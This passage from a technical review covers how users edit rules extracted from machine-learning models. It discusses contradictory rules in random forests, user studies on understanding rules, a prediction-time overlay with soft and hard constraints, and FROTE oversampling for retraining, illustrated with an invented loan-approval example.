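In *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic*, Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan (2026) examined such rules with RuleSense, a tool that displays large rule sets and helps experts search them for faults. One of their models, a random forest of 100 trees, classified the movements of fishing vessels as travelling forward, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring, and was right on 99.33% of 4,798 test cases. The trees contained 9,939 distinct rules, of which 113 were contradictory. They call two rules contradictory if one is strictly more general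 than the other and the two assign different classes. For example, "income > 50k, approve" would contradict "income > 50k AND age ≤ 30, refuse".

Other rules were merely implausible. The forest had 144 rules for entering or leaving port that did not use the distance to a port. Another 53 rules, for anchoring, set no upper limit on speed, and seven rules for trawling required minimum speeds that are unusually high for it. Removing the 113 contradictory rules did not affect accuracy, nor did removing the 144 port rules. Accuracy fell only after the removal of 353 port rules that set no limit on the minimum distance to a port. This changed the result for one vessel, about 3.7 kilometres from port, whose label may have been wrong.

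High accuracy had therefore not revealed the implausible rules. These rules could still be harmful even though they had no measured effect on accuracy, because the test cases may not have included the situations in which they matter. Four machine-learning experts who assessed RuleSense disagreed about how to treat contradictions between rules. One thought they signalled biased data. Two others said that contradictions are normal in a random forest, where each tree is trained on a different sample, and that they show where the model is uncertain. One of these two added that RuleSense treats each rule separately, whereas the forest's predictions combine all its trees, and that removing even redundant rules can change the balance among the trees. Andrienko and colleagues themselves advise against removing rules without representative test data.

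The forest decides by a vote of 100 trees, so the age limit rule describes the model poorly even though it accurately describes one tree. This also limits the effect of editing the rule. A user who corrects the age limit in that tree changes only one vote, and the forest will usually decide as before.

A second forest predicted levels of COVID-19 in Spanish provinces. An epidemiologist noticed that its rules treated the incidence in each earlier week separately and never captured whether cases were rising or falling. No change to a condition could fix this, so the remedy was a new feature for the trend. Checking the rules first can save users from adjusting thresholds when the problem is in the model's input data.

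### Rules that change after retraining

Trees in a forest can produce contradictory rules when they learn from different samples of the same records, so the rules could also change when a bank retrains its model on a new year of records. This comparison probably exaggerates the danger, because a random forest also restricts each split to a random selection of features, which makes its trees differ more. Small changes to the data can change an explanation significantly, and Lakkaraju and Bastani list this instability among the problems that fidelity does not capture.

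The extracted rules can change even when the model does not. If this year's applicants are slightly older, the deciles shift, and the nearest threshold available to BRCG may move from 30 to 32. A loan officer could mistake this for a change in lending policy. A condition may also disappear from the rules because a correlated feature now fits a little better.

The bank can separate the two causes by repeating the extraction. It first draws, say, 20 random samples of applicants and fits the rules to each while keeping the model fixed, so any differences come from the extraction. Then it retrains the model on each sample and fits the rules again. If the age condition appears in 19 of the 20 rule sets with nearly the same threshold, it is reasonable to edit. If it appears in only six, the officer should first change applicants' ages to check whether the model uses age at all.

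### How well people read rules

A faithful rule is useful for editing only if the reader understands what follows from it. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) tested this in two experiments, each with 45 people divided between three groups. Healthy participants imagined being a diabetes patient, and a fictitious system advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw rules, such as the temperature above which the advice would have been different. Another saw two similar past situations, one in which the same advice had proved correct and one in which different advice had. The third saw no explanation.

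In the first experiment, participants studied 18 situations with the system's advice and then faced 30 new ones without it. For each new one, they predicted the advice (forward simulation) and named the factor that decided it. People who had seen rules were better at naming the factor than either of the other groups (p < 0.001), but not significantly better at predicting the advice (p = 0.264). They also rated their own understanding higher than people without explanations did, but across all participants these ratings did not correlate significantly with performance on either task.

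An editor needs both abilities. Naming the decisive factor helps them choose which condition to change, and predicting the output helps them foresee what the change will do. Rules improved only the first, but with about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement in prediction. The participants also had to remember the rules during the test, whereas someone editing a rule has it on the screen. Still, having the rules in view doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In Chen and colleagues' later user study, people who could read a tree but not edit it predicted between 62% and 77% of the network's decisions, depending on the task.

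In the second experiment, the system was right only two-thirds of the time, and participants learned this from feedback before the test. They then saw the advice, with or without an explanation, and chose a dose. Both rules and examples made people follow the advice more often, even when it was wrong, and neither significantly improved their decisions. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001), but for rules it barely reached significance (p = 0.049), and only after van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person who rarely followed the advice. Still, a tendency to accept any advice that comes with an explanation would be a problem for editing, because users have to doubt a rule before they will correct it.

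### Whether lower fidelity leads to worse edits

The one direct test found no clear sign that people make less effective edits when they see less faithful rules, although all this suggests that they should. Chen and colleagues worried that an unfaithful tree could lead users to edit irrelevant features, so they measured each tree's fidelity, meaning how often it agreed with the neural network it described. Over 350 trials, fidelity averaged 97.5% for predicting incomes, 96.8% for house prices and 96.5% for heart disease. They compared fidelity with four outcomes: the edited model's accuracy on data like its original training data, its accuracy on the kind of data the users' guidelines described, and the distance of its rules from the original rules and from the guidelines. Nearly all the trends were indistinguishable from zero. The exception was house prices, where accuracy fell as fidelity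 rose, possibly because the more faithful trees were larger and users put less effort into editing them.

This is good evidence that an edit can still work when the rules disagree with the model on a few cases in a hundred, at least in a system like the one tested. We can learn little from it about low fidelity, because nearly all the trees were faithful, and data from around 97% fidelity would not show whether edits become ineffective at 80%. The average also covers all cases, so it could hide a local failure like the bank's.

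The models were also unusually easy to describe. Chen and colleagues limited the trees to four levels and the networks to about 150 neurons, and each task had only four or five features, which left little room for a hidden feature. Because their program builds the network from the user's rules, an edit takes effect even if the tree the user started from was slightly wrong. A wrong explanation would do more harm in an overlay on a bank's existing model, which is one argument for dropping the surrogate and letting the rules make the decisions. Chen and colleagues leave tests of low fidelity to future work, and suggest pruning the trees much harder or choosing a far more complex task.

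## Applying an edited rule at prediction time, without retraining

Daly and colleagues designed their overlay for edits that have to take effect at once. When an edit applies and the model's decision conflicts with it, the overlay alters the application slightly and runs the model again. They call the overlay a patch to use until the bank has enough data to retrain the model.

### The stored edit and the lookup

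Suppose a loan officer changes "age > 30" to "age > 26" in the approval rule. The system stores a feedback rule with three parts: the original rule (*e*, *p*), the edited rule (*e′*, *p′*) and a transformation *t*, which alters an applicant's features before the second run.

The officer writes only the edited rule, and the program builds the transformation from a template. *Hybrid User Contributed Rules and Machine Learning Framework* (Daly, Nair and colleagues, 2022), a patent application for the same system, describes a template for each kind of edit, which the program fills in with the feature and the value that the user changed. A user can change a value, change a comparison, add a condition or delete one.

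In the paper's tic-tac-toe example of a deletion, the extracted rule for a win by X requires an X in all three squares of the top row and a blank square at the bottom right. The last condition is superfluous, so the user deletes it. When given a board with three X's in the top row and an O at the bottom right, the model predicts no win. The program then blanks the corner and runs the model again, and this time the model predicts a win.

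The feedback rules go into a table indexed by the original clause and its class. For each new applicant, the program works through these steps:

1. Run the model to get a prediction.
2. Find the extracted clauses for the predicted class that the applicant satisfies. These are the explanations of the prediction.
3. Look up the feedback rules stored under those clauses. If that gives no result, go through all the other feedback rules.
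4. Skip a feedback rule if the applicant fails both its original and its edited clause.
5. Work out which class the feedback rule requires. This is the edited rule's class if the applicant satisfies the edited clause, and the opposite class if the applicant satisfies only the original one.
6. If the model predicted that class, return the prediction. Otherwise, apply the transformation and run the model on the altered applicant.

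The program then returns the model's prediction for the altered applicant if the constraint is soft, or the class that the feedback rule requires if it is hard.

The bank's new age limit needs the search through the other feedback rules in step 3. The model refused the 28-year-old, so her explanation is a refusal clause. The officer edited an approval clause, so the first lookup finds nothing. The step 3 search also finds edits whose original clause no longer appears among the explanations because the bank has retrained the model. Without this search, users would have to repeat the same correction after each retraining.

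The published pseudo-code needs an instruction to stop once an edit succeeds. As printed, each feedback rule that the program evaluates overwrites the previous result, so a later rule that doesn't apply can erase a successful edit. The omission is probably a mistake, since in the accompanying text the program returns a successful result to the user.

Every disagreement between the model and a feedback rule requires another run of the model, and an applicant may fall under several feedback rules. Alkan and colleagues, who include all four inventors of the overlay, warn that this delay may be unwelcome in finance or spam detection. The original paper gave spam detection as an example of a setting that cannot wait for retraining. Whether the delay at prediction time or the delay from retraining matters more depends on how slow the model is and how many edits have accumulated.

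### An applicant aged 28

The transformation has to satisfy one condition for every case *x*:

*e′*(*x*) = 1 if and only if *e*(*t*(*x*)) = 1.

The altered applicant must satisfy the old clause exactly when the real applicant satisfies the new one. The model learned from decisions made under the old limit, so the transformation expresses the new policy in terms of that limit. When the limit falls from 30 to 26, the second run treats applicants aged 27 to 30 who meet the other conditions as 31-year-olds. Everyone else keeps their real age. This age of 31 is the old threshold plus a margin, which defaults to 1 and which the bank can set separately for each feature.

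An invented model shows what happens next. For applicants with a master's degree and an income between 50k and 120k, suppose that the bank's model adds up a score:

score = 10 × (age − 31) + (income in thousands − 55) − 60 for missed repayments.

It approves anyone with a score above zero. The table includes applicants G and H from the earlier list of ten and two new applicants, K and L.

| Applicant | Age | Income | Missed repayments | First score | Age in second run | Second score | Soft constraint | Hard constraint |
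|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 28 | 60k | no | −25 | 31 | 5 | approve | approve |
| K | 28 | 60k | yes | −85 | 31 | −55 | refuse | approve |
| L | 28 | 52k | no | −33 | 31 | −3 | refuse | approve |
| H | 36 | 58k | yes | −7 | 36 | −7 | refuse | approve |

The model rejects all four applicants at first. In the second run it approves G, because her age was the only reason for her rejection, so she gets the loan under either kind of constraint. K has the same age and income, but the model would reject him even at 31 because of his missed repayments, so he gets the loan only under a hard constraint.

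This is the advantage of the overlay over the simple filter described earlier. The second run checks whether the edited feature caused the applicant's refusal, and it still uses everything else the model learned. The results for L and H are less satisfactory. L has no missed repayments and satisfies the new policy, but the soft constraint still refuses her. H is 36, so the change in the age limit shouldn't affect him, but the hard constraint gives him a loan.

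### Narrowing a rule

Suppose the bank instead raises the limit from 30 to 35. Applicants aged 31 to 35 satisfy the original clause but fail the edited one, so the feedback rule requires a refusal. The transformation sets their age to 29, the old threshold minus the margin, so that they no longer satisfy the original clause.

A 33-year-old with an income of 60k has a score of 25, and the model approves her. With her age changed to 29, her score is −15, so the soft constraint refuses her. Another 33-year-old earns 80k and has a score of 45. With his age changed to 29, his score is still 5 because of his higher income. The soft constraint therefore lets his approval stand, while a hard constraint refuses both applicants.

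The soft result for the second applicant is reasonable if the bank regards age as one consideration among several. If the bank's policy is that nobody under 36 may have the loan, the soft constraint has failed to enforce it. The clause "age > 35" looks the same in both cases, so the officer has to specify whether the constraint is hard or soft as well as the age threshold.

### Changing a category or a class

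Categories have no order, so the program can't move a value just past a threshold. Daly and colleagues give the example of a user who replaces "education = Masters" with "education = Doctorate" and keeps the class. The transformation changes an applicant's doctorate to a master's degree, which satisfies the old clause. It changes a master's degree to one of the remaining qualifications, drawn at random. Other applicants' qualifications stay the same.

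The random draw is a weakness because the same applicant can get different answers if he applies twice. Suppose the data has four levels of education and the applicant has a master's degree. The model approves him with a master's or a doctorate but refuses him with either of the lower two levels. Under the edited rule he should lose his approval. But the program replaces his master's with one of the other three levels at random, so there is a one-in-three chance that it draws the doctorate and he keeps the loan. A bank could avoid this inconsistency by fixing the substitute value in advance.

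Substitution works better when the category is new. In the earlier bank-marketing example, the campaign outcome "renewed" was not in the model's training data. If the user adds it to the rule for likely subscribers, the program can replace "renewed" with "success" before passing a client's data to the model.

The user may also decide that the class is wrong. The transformation then has to satisfy the reverse condition, *e′*(*x*) = 1 if and only if *e*(*t*(*x*)) = 0. In one example, the extracted clause approves applicants over 26, and the user changes it so that applicants over 30 receive the other class. A bank might want this for a loan that it now reserves for young people. The program changes a 40-year-old applicant's age to 25 before passing the application to the model. The old clause does not hold at 25, so the model should refuse the application. Applicants aged 27 to 30 are still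 approved.

The transformation as printed would also change a 24-year-old applicant's age to 27, which would tend to get her approved. The program never applies it to her, because she fails both the original and the edited clause, so step 4 skips the rule. This is correct, because refusing older applicants is no reason to start lending to younger ones.

### How far a hard constraint reaches

H also satisfied the approval clause before the edit, but the clause then only described the model, so the model's refusal stood. Once the officer edits the clause and the bank treats it as a hard constraint, the bank must approve anyone who satisfies it. H therefore gets the loan, although the officer's edit concerned only people aged 27 to 30.

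A hard edit thus enforces the whole clause, including the parts the user didn't change. Daly and colleagues describe this in the patent application, where rules under a hard constraint have higher priority than the model. A user focused on one threshold may easily overlook this. The bank could limit the hard constraint to applicants who satisfy exactly one of the two clauses. That would leave the outcome for H unchanged, and K would still get his loan.

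The opposite class in step 5 causes a different error. Suppose the officer enters the new limit in the refusal clause instead, changing "age ≤ 30 AND income ≤ 120k" to "age ≤ 26 AND income ≤ 120k". The result for G is the same as before. She satisfies only the original clause, so the feedback rule requires approval, and the model approves her as a 31-year-old.

A 28-year-old who earns 45k also satisfies the original clause but not the edited one, so the feedback rule requires approval for her too. The model refuses people on that income at any age, and it still refuses her under a soft constraint. Under a hard constraint the bank lends to her, even though the other refusal clause, "income ≤ 50k", is unedited and still covers her. The clauses of a rule set are alternatives, so a person who no longer satisfies one may still belong to the class because of another.

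This may be why Alkan and colleagues, when they compared the overlay with retraining, found that hard constraints did badly on cases that the feedback rules didn't cover, where the edits should change little. Step 5 also limits the published algorithm to two-class problems. Daly and colleagues expect their ideas to extend to more classes, but when a case is moved out of one of three classes, there is no single opposite class to assign it to.

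They recommend hard constraints for matters such as regulatory compliance. A hard constraint is safest there if the rule contains everything the regulation requires, because the model no longer affects the decision for anyone the rule covers. A soft constraint is better for an officer who wants to correct one threshold and trusts the model on the rest.

### When the model's boundary is somewhere else

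The soft constraint depends on the extracted threshold being close to the model's own, which it isn't for L. The model's age limit varies with income instead of staying fixed at 30. Someone who earns 60k needs to be older than 30.5, while L, who earns 52k, needs to be older than 31.3. At 31 she is still slightly too young, so the second run doesn't change the decision.

K is still refused because of something the officer wanted to keep, while L is still refused because the extracted rule was slightly inaccurate. The program's output does not distinguish the two cases.

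With a larger margin of 2, the second run would use an age of 32 for L, her score would be 7 and she would get the loan. K would still have a score of −45. But a much larger margin would defeat its purpose. With a margin of 7, the second run would use an age of 37 for K, his score would be 5 and his age would outweigh his missed repayments. The best margin depends on how the model weighs one feature against another, which the extracted rules do not show.

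The relative size of the default margin of 1 also depends on the feature's scale. It is small for age and negligible for income in whole dollars. For a feature that runs from 0 to 1, it would put the altered value outside the possible range. Whoever sets up the overlay should choose the margins by trying them on real cases.

Daly and colleagues acknowledge that they use the extracted clauses to approximate the model's boundary, and suggest flip points as an alternative. *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (Yousefzadeh, 2020) defines a flip point as an input for which the model gives "yes" and "no" equal scores, so a flip point lies exactly on the boundary. In the invented example, changing only age gives a flip point at age 30.5 for G, 31.3 for L and 36.5 for K. An overlay could use these ages to measure how far the model's real boundary is from the extracted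 one.

It would still need a limit on how far it may move an applicant. If it moved everyone past their flip point, K would also get a loan, and the soft constraint would have the same effect as the hard one. In this example, a reasonable limit might be two or three years beyond the old threshold, which would separate L from K.

If the age condition is only a proxy, as in the earlier example of the 200 applicants, the second run will rarely change the decision. Anyone who checked a log of the second runs would see the problem.

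The soft constraint loses most of its advantage over a filter when the edit adds a condition. Suppose the officer adds "occupation = Sales" to the approval clause. An engineer who used to qualify now has to fail the old clause in the second run. The old clause doesn't mention occupation, so the program can meet the condition on *t* only by lowering his age or income or changing his degree. The model will then probably refuse him, but the second run will have tested one of those features and not his occupation.

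### Three experiments with a simulated user

Daly and colleagues tested the overlay on four datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmarks. The tasks were to recognise wins among 958 finished games of tic-tac-toe, detect forgeries among 1,372 banknotes, classify 569 breast tumours, and predict the responses of 45,211 clients to a bank's telephone marketing. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much like the invented score. They repeated the test 50 times, each time shuffling the data and keeping 20% of the cases for testing.

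A program simulated the user. BRCG, the rule learner described earlier, produced one rule set from the complete dataset to represent the user's knowledge and another from the model's predictions to serve as the explanation. The program presented new cases one at a time. If no feedback rule applied to a case, it compared the explanation and predicted label with the user's clause and label. If they differed, it stored the user's clause and label as a feedback rule.

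| Experiment | Model inside the overlay | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | trained on 20% of the data, retrained after each further 20% | the same model without the overlay | soft constraints raised accuracy between retrainings and usually beat hard ones; hard constraints were best on tic-tac-toe |
| 2 | trained on 20%, never retrained | a model retrained after each further 20% | the retrained model passed the soft overlay at its first retraining on tic-tac-toe; the frozen model lost little on banknotes |
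| 3 | trained on 2%, never retrained | active learning, which also started from 2% | hard constraints soon beat active learning; active learning soon beat soft constraints |

The first experiment is closest to the intended use, in which the bank has a model that works reasonably well, users correct it for a while, and then the bank retrains it. Daly and colleagues measured the overlay's accuracy halfway through each new portion of data as well as at the end, to see whether the corrections helped before retraining brought the model up to date. The corrections did help, and soft constraints gave the better results on most of the datasets, which suggests that the model had captured information that the short rules left out. The paper plots the accuracies without tabulating them, so the sizes of the gains are hard to state precisely.

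Tic-tac-toe is the exception because rules describe it perfectly. Three X's in a row win, whatever is in the other six squares. The user's rule set classified 99.2% of the games correctly, compared with 90.3% of the marketing clients and 97.6% of the cases in each of the other two datasets. If a correct rule determines the answer, running the model again cannot improve on that answer and may well give a different one. Rules describe most decisions about people less completely, although they come close for legal entitlements.

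The second experiment tested whether rules could replace more data by removing retraining from the overlay. They nearly could for banknotes, where a model trained on a fifth of the data, about 274 banknotes, performed almost as well as one that kept learning. On tic-tac-toe, the frozen model fell behind immediately, and soft constraints couldn't make up for what it had failed to learn.

The third experiment, the comparison with active learning described earlier, was an extreme case of this. The models were first trained on 2% of the data, which is about 11 tumours or 19 games, and hardly any model would be useful after so few examples. Active learning then received 200 more labels, which brought the total to well over a third of the tumour dataset but only about 2.4% of the marketing clients.

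Hard constraints did well here because they bypass the weak model wherever a rule applies, while soft constraints still depend on it. Daly and colleagues suggest watching how quickly the two diverge. If they diverge quickly, the model may no longer reflect current decisions, and the bank should retrain it.

The suggestion is practical, since the program computes both answers anyway. But the gap between them can include cases the model got right. K adds to the gap, for example, but the model was right to keep refusing him if the bank still cares about missed repayments. A bank would have to look at a sample of the disagreements before concluding that the model was out of date.

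### What the simulation leaves open

The simulated user's feedback rules came from all the data, including the 20% later used for testing, so they partly reflected the test labels. How much this inflated the results probably depends on the dataset. The rule sets for the marketing data had only four clauses between them, too few to fit individual clients among 45,211. But the breast cancer test set had only about 114 tumours, so a threshold that correctly classified one more by luck would raise the accuracy by almost a percentage point.

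Learning the user's rules from the training portion alone would have removed this problem but left a second. In the first experiment, the user's rules summarised the whole dataset while the model had seen a fifth of it, so any method that could pass on the extra information was likely to bring some improvement. The experiments show that the overlay can pass it on. They don't compare the overlay with the user's rules alone, which would have shown how much the model contributed.

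In another respect, the simulation was harder for the overlay than real use would be. The program replaced the model's clause with the user's clause, which might have few conditions in common with it, instead of making a small change such as moving a threshold from 30 to 26. Soft constraints are weakest when the transformation has to connect two very different clauses, so they may work better for small policy changes than these results suggest.

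No policy changed in the experiments. The training cases, corrections and test cases all came from the same dataset in random order, and their labels followed the same pattern. So the experiments tested whether rules can compensate for a shortage of data. The bank, by contrast, has plenty of data, but all of it reflects the old limit. A direct test would change the labels according to a new rule, leave the model unchanged and count how many of the affected cases the overlay got right.

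People would also write worse rules than the program did. In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), a study that combined experiments on people with simulations, users chose which features a program should use to recognise positive and negative opinions in text. On average their changes did not improve that program, and may have made it generalise less well. Selecting features differs from editing rules, so the finding doesn't transfer directly, but it shows that well-meant local changes can fail to help. A simulation with a nearly perfect user could not have revealed this. The students who built rules for Chen and colleagues were often unsure about thresholds, which the overlay relies on people to correct.

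An officer implementing an official age limit knows the correct number, so the main risks come from the mechanism, such as an extracted boundary in the wrong place or a hard constraint that covers more people than she intended. Feedback rules could also conflict with each other, a case the simulation excluded.

### The rule on the screen

After an edit, the displayed explanation may no longer describe the model. For example, the model on its own approves a 28-year-old woman with an income of 90k and a score of 5. The edited rule also results in approval, so the program skips the transformation and returns her result with the officer's rule as the explanation: age > 26 AND income > 50k AND education = Masters. A comment in the pseudo-code for this step reads "model is already capturing this rule".

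The program has checked only that the two labels match. The model has no age limit at 26, and it approved this applicant because her high income made up for her age. If her income had been 60k, it would have refused her. The officer may still conclude from the screen that the model has learned the new policy and doesn't need retraining.

Teso and colleagues warn that unfaithful explanations can lead users to correct faults that the model doesn't have. The overlay can also hide a real fault. If a user deletes an objectionable condition from a clause, everyone whose label already agrees with the edited clause gets an explanation without that condition, even though the model may still use the feature. A later user would then see no reason to object.

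This design is defensible for hard constraints but not for soft ones. The bank's customers are subject to the decisions of the whole system, and the model is only one part of it. Under a hard constraint with no conflicting rules, everyone who satisfies the edited clause gets a loan, so the clause truthfully describes what the system does. Under a soft constraint, K satisfies every condition of the displayed rule and is still refused. The published algorithm returns that refusal together with the rule that calls for approval, because this was the last feedback rule that applied to him.

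Narrowing a rule can make the displayed result even odder. Under a soft constraint, the 33-year-old with an income of 80k kept his approval when the age limit rose to 35. The program returns the edited clause with his result, so he sees his loan approved alongside a rule that requires him to be over 35.

The output is more informative when the second run changes the decision, because the program then returns the edited rule with a description of the transformation. G's record could show that the model refused her at 28 and approved her when her age was changed to 31, so an auditor could see exactly what the overlay did. The bank can also undo an edit by deleting its entry from the table, because the model itself is unchanged.

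The patent application describes a fuller output that would remove much of the confusion: the model's own prediction, the original explanation, the transformation and the final prediction with the user's clause. If the screen showed all of these and labelled the clause as a user's rule, users could distinguish it from the model's reasoning. The program could also test whether the model has captured the rule by running the model on the same applicant at ages 26 and 27. For an applicant with an income of 60k, the invented model refuses at both ages, so the new limit exists only in the overlay.

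## Retraining a model to follow an edited rule

To build the new age limit into the model itself, the bank has to change its training data and retrain it. Alkan and colleagues designed FROTE (Feedback Rule-Based Oversampling Technique) for this. It adds artificial applicants who meet the new rule's conditions and are labelled with the class the rule assigns, so that a model trained on the enlarged data moves its decision boundary towards the rule.

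FROTE needs the training data, the feedback rules and the training algorithm. It runs the algorithm without needing access to its internals, so the same procedure works for a logistic regression, a random forest or a vendor's proprietary method. *AIMEE*, the rule-editing tool for developers, offers a similar step through a user interface.

### What the new model should achieve

The retrained model should follow the rules where they apply and stay accurate everywhere else. With the measures Alkan and colleagues used in their experiments, the quantity to minimise is

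*J* = Σ *cᵣ*(1 − *aᵣ*) (over all rules *r*) + *c₀*(1 − *F*).

Here *cᵣ* is the share of cases that rule *r* covers, and *aᵣ* is the model-rule agreement, the share of those cases where the model's prediction matches the rule's. *c₀* is the share of cases that no rule covers. *F*, the model's F1 score on those uncovered cases, combines the share of its approvals that are correct with the share of deserving cases that it approves. A perfect model has a *J* of 0.

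The formula assumes that no two rules cover the same case. If two rules overlap and disagree, the bank can exclude the overlap from both, write a separate rule for it that gives each class a probability, or ask the experts to resolve the conflict.

Agreement measures how closely the retrained model follows the rule as written. Applicant K satisfies the new rule but has missed repayments. If the retrained model still refuses him, the refusal counts as an error in *J*. FROTE therefore treats a rule much like a hard constraint, and has no equivalent of the overlay's second run. A bank that wants to keep refusing people like K has to add "no missed repayments" to the clause.

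### The old records

Some past applicants satisfy the new rule but are labelled as refused, because the bank applied the old limit. FROTE can start with these records relabelled to match the rule, removed, or left unchanged.

Relabelling by rule is quick because nobody has to read the files, but it turns K's refusal into an approval, where a person reading the records would have decided differently. Dropping the records avoids false labels but leaves fewer training examples. Leaving them alone may be the only choice if the bank doesn't want its data altered, but then the old refusals conflict with the artificial approvals. Alkan and colleagues relabelled in their main experiments and found that results varied more with the other two options.

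Relabelling may not be enough, though. If people under 30 knew about the old limit and rarely applied, the bank has few records to relabel, so the model has little data to learn the new limit from.

### One round by hand

FROTE creates applicants by adapting SMOTE, a method from 2002 that enlarges a small class by adding new cases between existing ones. For example, two past applicants, M and N, have master's degrees and satisfy the new rule. M is 27 and earns 70k. The bank refused her under the old limit, and the program has relabelled her as approved. N is 31, earns 60k and got his loan.

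The program takes M as the base row. It finds her five nearest neighbours among the applicants who satisfy the same rule, whatever their class, and picks one at random, in this case N. For a numerical feature it then calculates

new value = M's value + *ω* × (N's value − M's value),

where *ω* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *ω* is 0.5, the artificial applicant is 29 and earns 65k. Categorical features take the most common value among the five neighbours, as long as it satisfies the rule. The label comes from the rule, so this applicant is an approval. The invented scoring model used for the overlay would refuse her with a score of −10, so she gives the algorithm a reason to move the boundary.

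Suppose the program creates 20 such applicants, adds them to 1,000 existing records and retrains the model. It then tests the new model on the original 1,000 records, 100 of which the rule covers. The table also shows a second batch with worse results.

| Model | Agreement inside the rule | F1 outside | *J*, equal weights | *J*, weighted by coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the round | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.200 | 0.120 |
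| After batch 1 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.165 | 0.121 |
| After batch 2 instead | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.220 | 0.236 |

Alkan and colleagues weight agreement and F1 equally during the run, because the share of future cases the rules will cover is not yet known. The program therefore keeps batch 1, which lowers *J* from 0.200 to 0.165, and would discard batch 2. The next round starts from the resulting dataset. The loop ends after a set number of rounds (200 in the experiments) or when the artificial rows reach a quota, usually half the size of the original data.

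The last column shows a side effect of weighting the two parts equally. If the bank weighted them by coverage, batch 1 would look very slightly harmful. When a rule covers a tenth of applicants, equal weights make each covered applicant count nine times as much as anyone else, so the loop allows some loss of accuracy outside the rule in exchange for more agreement inside it. A bank with a good estimate of its future applicants could weight each part by its real share of them.

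### Choosing the base rows

The simplest way to choose base rows is at random from the records each rule covers. Alkan and colleagues also tried an integer program that prefers records near the model's boundary, where an extra example should have the most effect. It looks at each record's ten nearest neighbours and the classes the model predicts for them. If the classes are about evenly mixed, the record gets a weight of 3, and otherwise a weight of 1. The program then solves:

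maximise Σ *wᵢzᵢ* (over all covered records *i*)

subject to *k* + 1 ≤ Σ *zᵢ* (over the records that rule *j* covers) ≤ *η*/*m*, for every rule *j*.

*wᵢ* is the weight, and *zᵢ* is 1 if the program selects record *i* and 0 otherwise. *k* is the number of neighbours used to create a row, *η* the number of rows per round and *m* the number of rules. With 5 neighbours, 20 rows and 3 rules, each rule gets 6 base rows. With 5 rules, the upper limit would be 4 base rows per rule, below the minimum of 6, so the program as printed needs more rows per round when there are more rules.

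The integer program's extra work brought little benefit. Across 24 combinations of dataset and model, random selection improved *J* more in 11, the integer program improved it more in 8, and the two tied in 5. Alkan and colleagues suggest that the integer program may overfit the training data. However, it usually needed fewer artificial rows, which might matter to a bank that has to explain each one to an auditor. To edit a logistic regression on nursery-school applications, it added rows equal to 3.1% of the dataset, compared with 14.4% for random selection.

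FROTE needs a rule to cover at least six records, one as a base row and five as its neighbours. Suppose the bank introduces a loan for young high earners with the rule "age ≤ 26 AND income > 120k AND education = Doctorate". Only two past applicants meet all three conditions, so FROTE looks for the condition whose removal brings in the most records. Removing the income condition gives 5 matching records, removing the education condition gives 9, and removing the age limit gives 40. FROTE therefore drops the age limit and uses the 40 records as base rows. When the count is still below six after a removal, FROTE repeats the step.

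The artificial applicants must still satisfy the full rule, so the program gives them ages of 26 or less. But their other features come from older people, so a 25-year-old might have a 45-year-old's mortgage.

### Gains by dataset and model

The experiments used eight public datasets and three kinds of model: logistic regression, a random forest, and LightGBM, which builds each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. To simulate users, Alkan and colleagues extracted rules from each model with BRCG and altered them at random by reversing a comparison, replacing a value and adding a condition from another rule. Every rule covered between 5% and 25% of the cases, and most runs used one, three or five rules. The share of covered cases available for training ranged from 0% to 40%.

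The table gives the average changes with random selection of base rows.

| Dataset | Agreement, random forest | Agreement, LightGBM | Agreement, logistic regression | F1 outside, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | +0.002 | +0.014 | +0.039 | −0.006 |
| Car | +0.015 | +0.024 | +0.109 | −0.026 |
| Mushroom | +0.002 | +0.018 | +0.024 | 0.000 |
| Adult (incomes) | +0.012 | +0.026 | +0.075 | −0.003 |
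| Wine | +0.020 | +0.037 | +0.354 | −0.023 |
| Contraceptive | +0.059 | +0.049 | +0.095 | −0.010 |
| Nursery | +0.074 | +0.082 | +0.131 | −0.008 |
| Splice (DNA) | +0.009 | +0.032 | +0.035 | −0.004 |

Alkan and colleagues describe these as gains over a model trained on the initial dataset. The initial dataset is probably the relabelled data that FROTE starts from, since relabelling alone should raise agreement by more than the smallest gains in the table. If so, the table shows only the gains from adding artificial rows after relabelling, and the full effect of the edit is larger.

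The gain over relabelling was greatest when the training data contained no cases covered by the rules. Logistic regression gained the most of any model, but it performed worse on cases outside the rules. On the car data, its agreement with the rules rose by about 11 percentage points, while its F1 outside them fell by 0.026. For the two tree-based models, the average drop in F1 outside the rules was never more than 0.001.

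The difference arises because a logistic regression has one weight for age, so raising the scores of 28-year-olds with master's degrees also changes the scores of 28-year-olds without them. A tree can add a branch for the people the rule covers without changing the scores of others. Logistic regression also needed far more artificial data. For predicting incomes, it needed up to 36% of the dataset's size on average, compared with 0.5% for the forest. Adding artificial rows eventually lowers accuracy more than it raises agreement with the rule, at a point that depends on the data and the model.

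The gains behind these averages vary widely. The forest's average gain of 0.074 on the nursery data has a standard deviation of 0.226, so many runs gained almost nothing and some gained a lot. A bank with one rule to enforce therefore can't count on getting the average gain. The improvement persisted with up to 20 rules, although for some datasets Alkan and colleagues could not find 15 or 20 rules that didn't conflict.

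### When the rule is wrong

A model that follows a bad rule scores as high on agreement as one that follows a good rule. FROTE lets an expert express doubt about a rule by giving it a probability *p*. An artificial applicant then gets the rule's class with probability *p*. Otherwise it gets a different class, that of the base row where possible.

To test this, Alkan and colleagues trained a logistic regression with one rule and no training cases that the rule covered. The test cases kept their original labels, even where the rule disagreed. On the wine data, the share of correct predictions on cases the rule covered rose by 0.338 with full confidence in the rule and by 0.448 with *p* at 0.6. On the mushroom data the best value of *p* was 0.8, and on the breast cancer data *p* made almost no difference. Even full confidence helped, perhaps because the model had no training cases of this kind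 and a partly correct rule was better than nothing. But overall performance on wine fell by about 0.01 whatever the value of *p*, and the spread between runs was larger than the differences between the settings.

The bank would also need a value for *p*, and Teso and colleagues note that experts can find such probabilities difficult to supply. The bank wouldn't have this problem with an official age limit.

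### Retraining against the overlay

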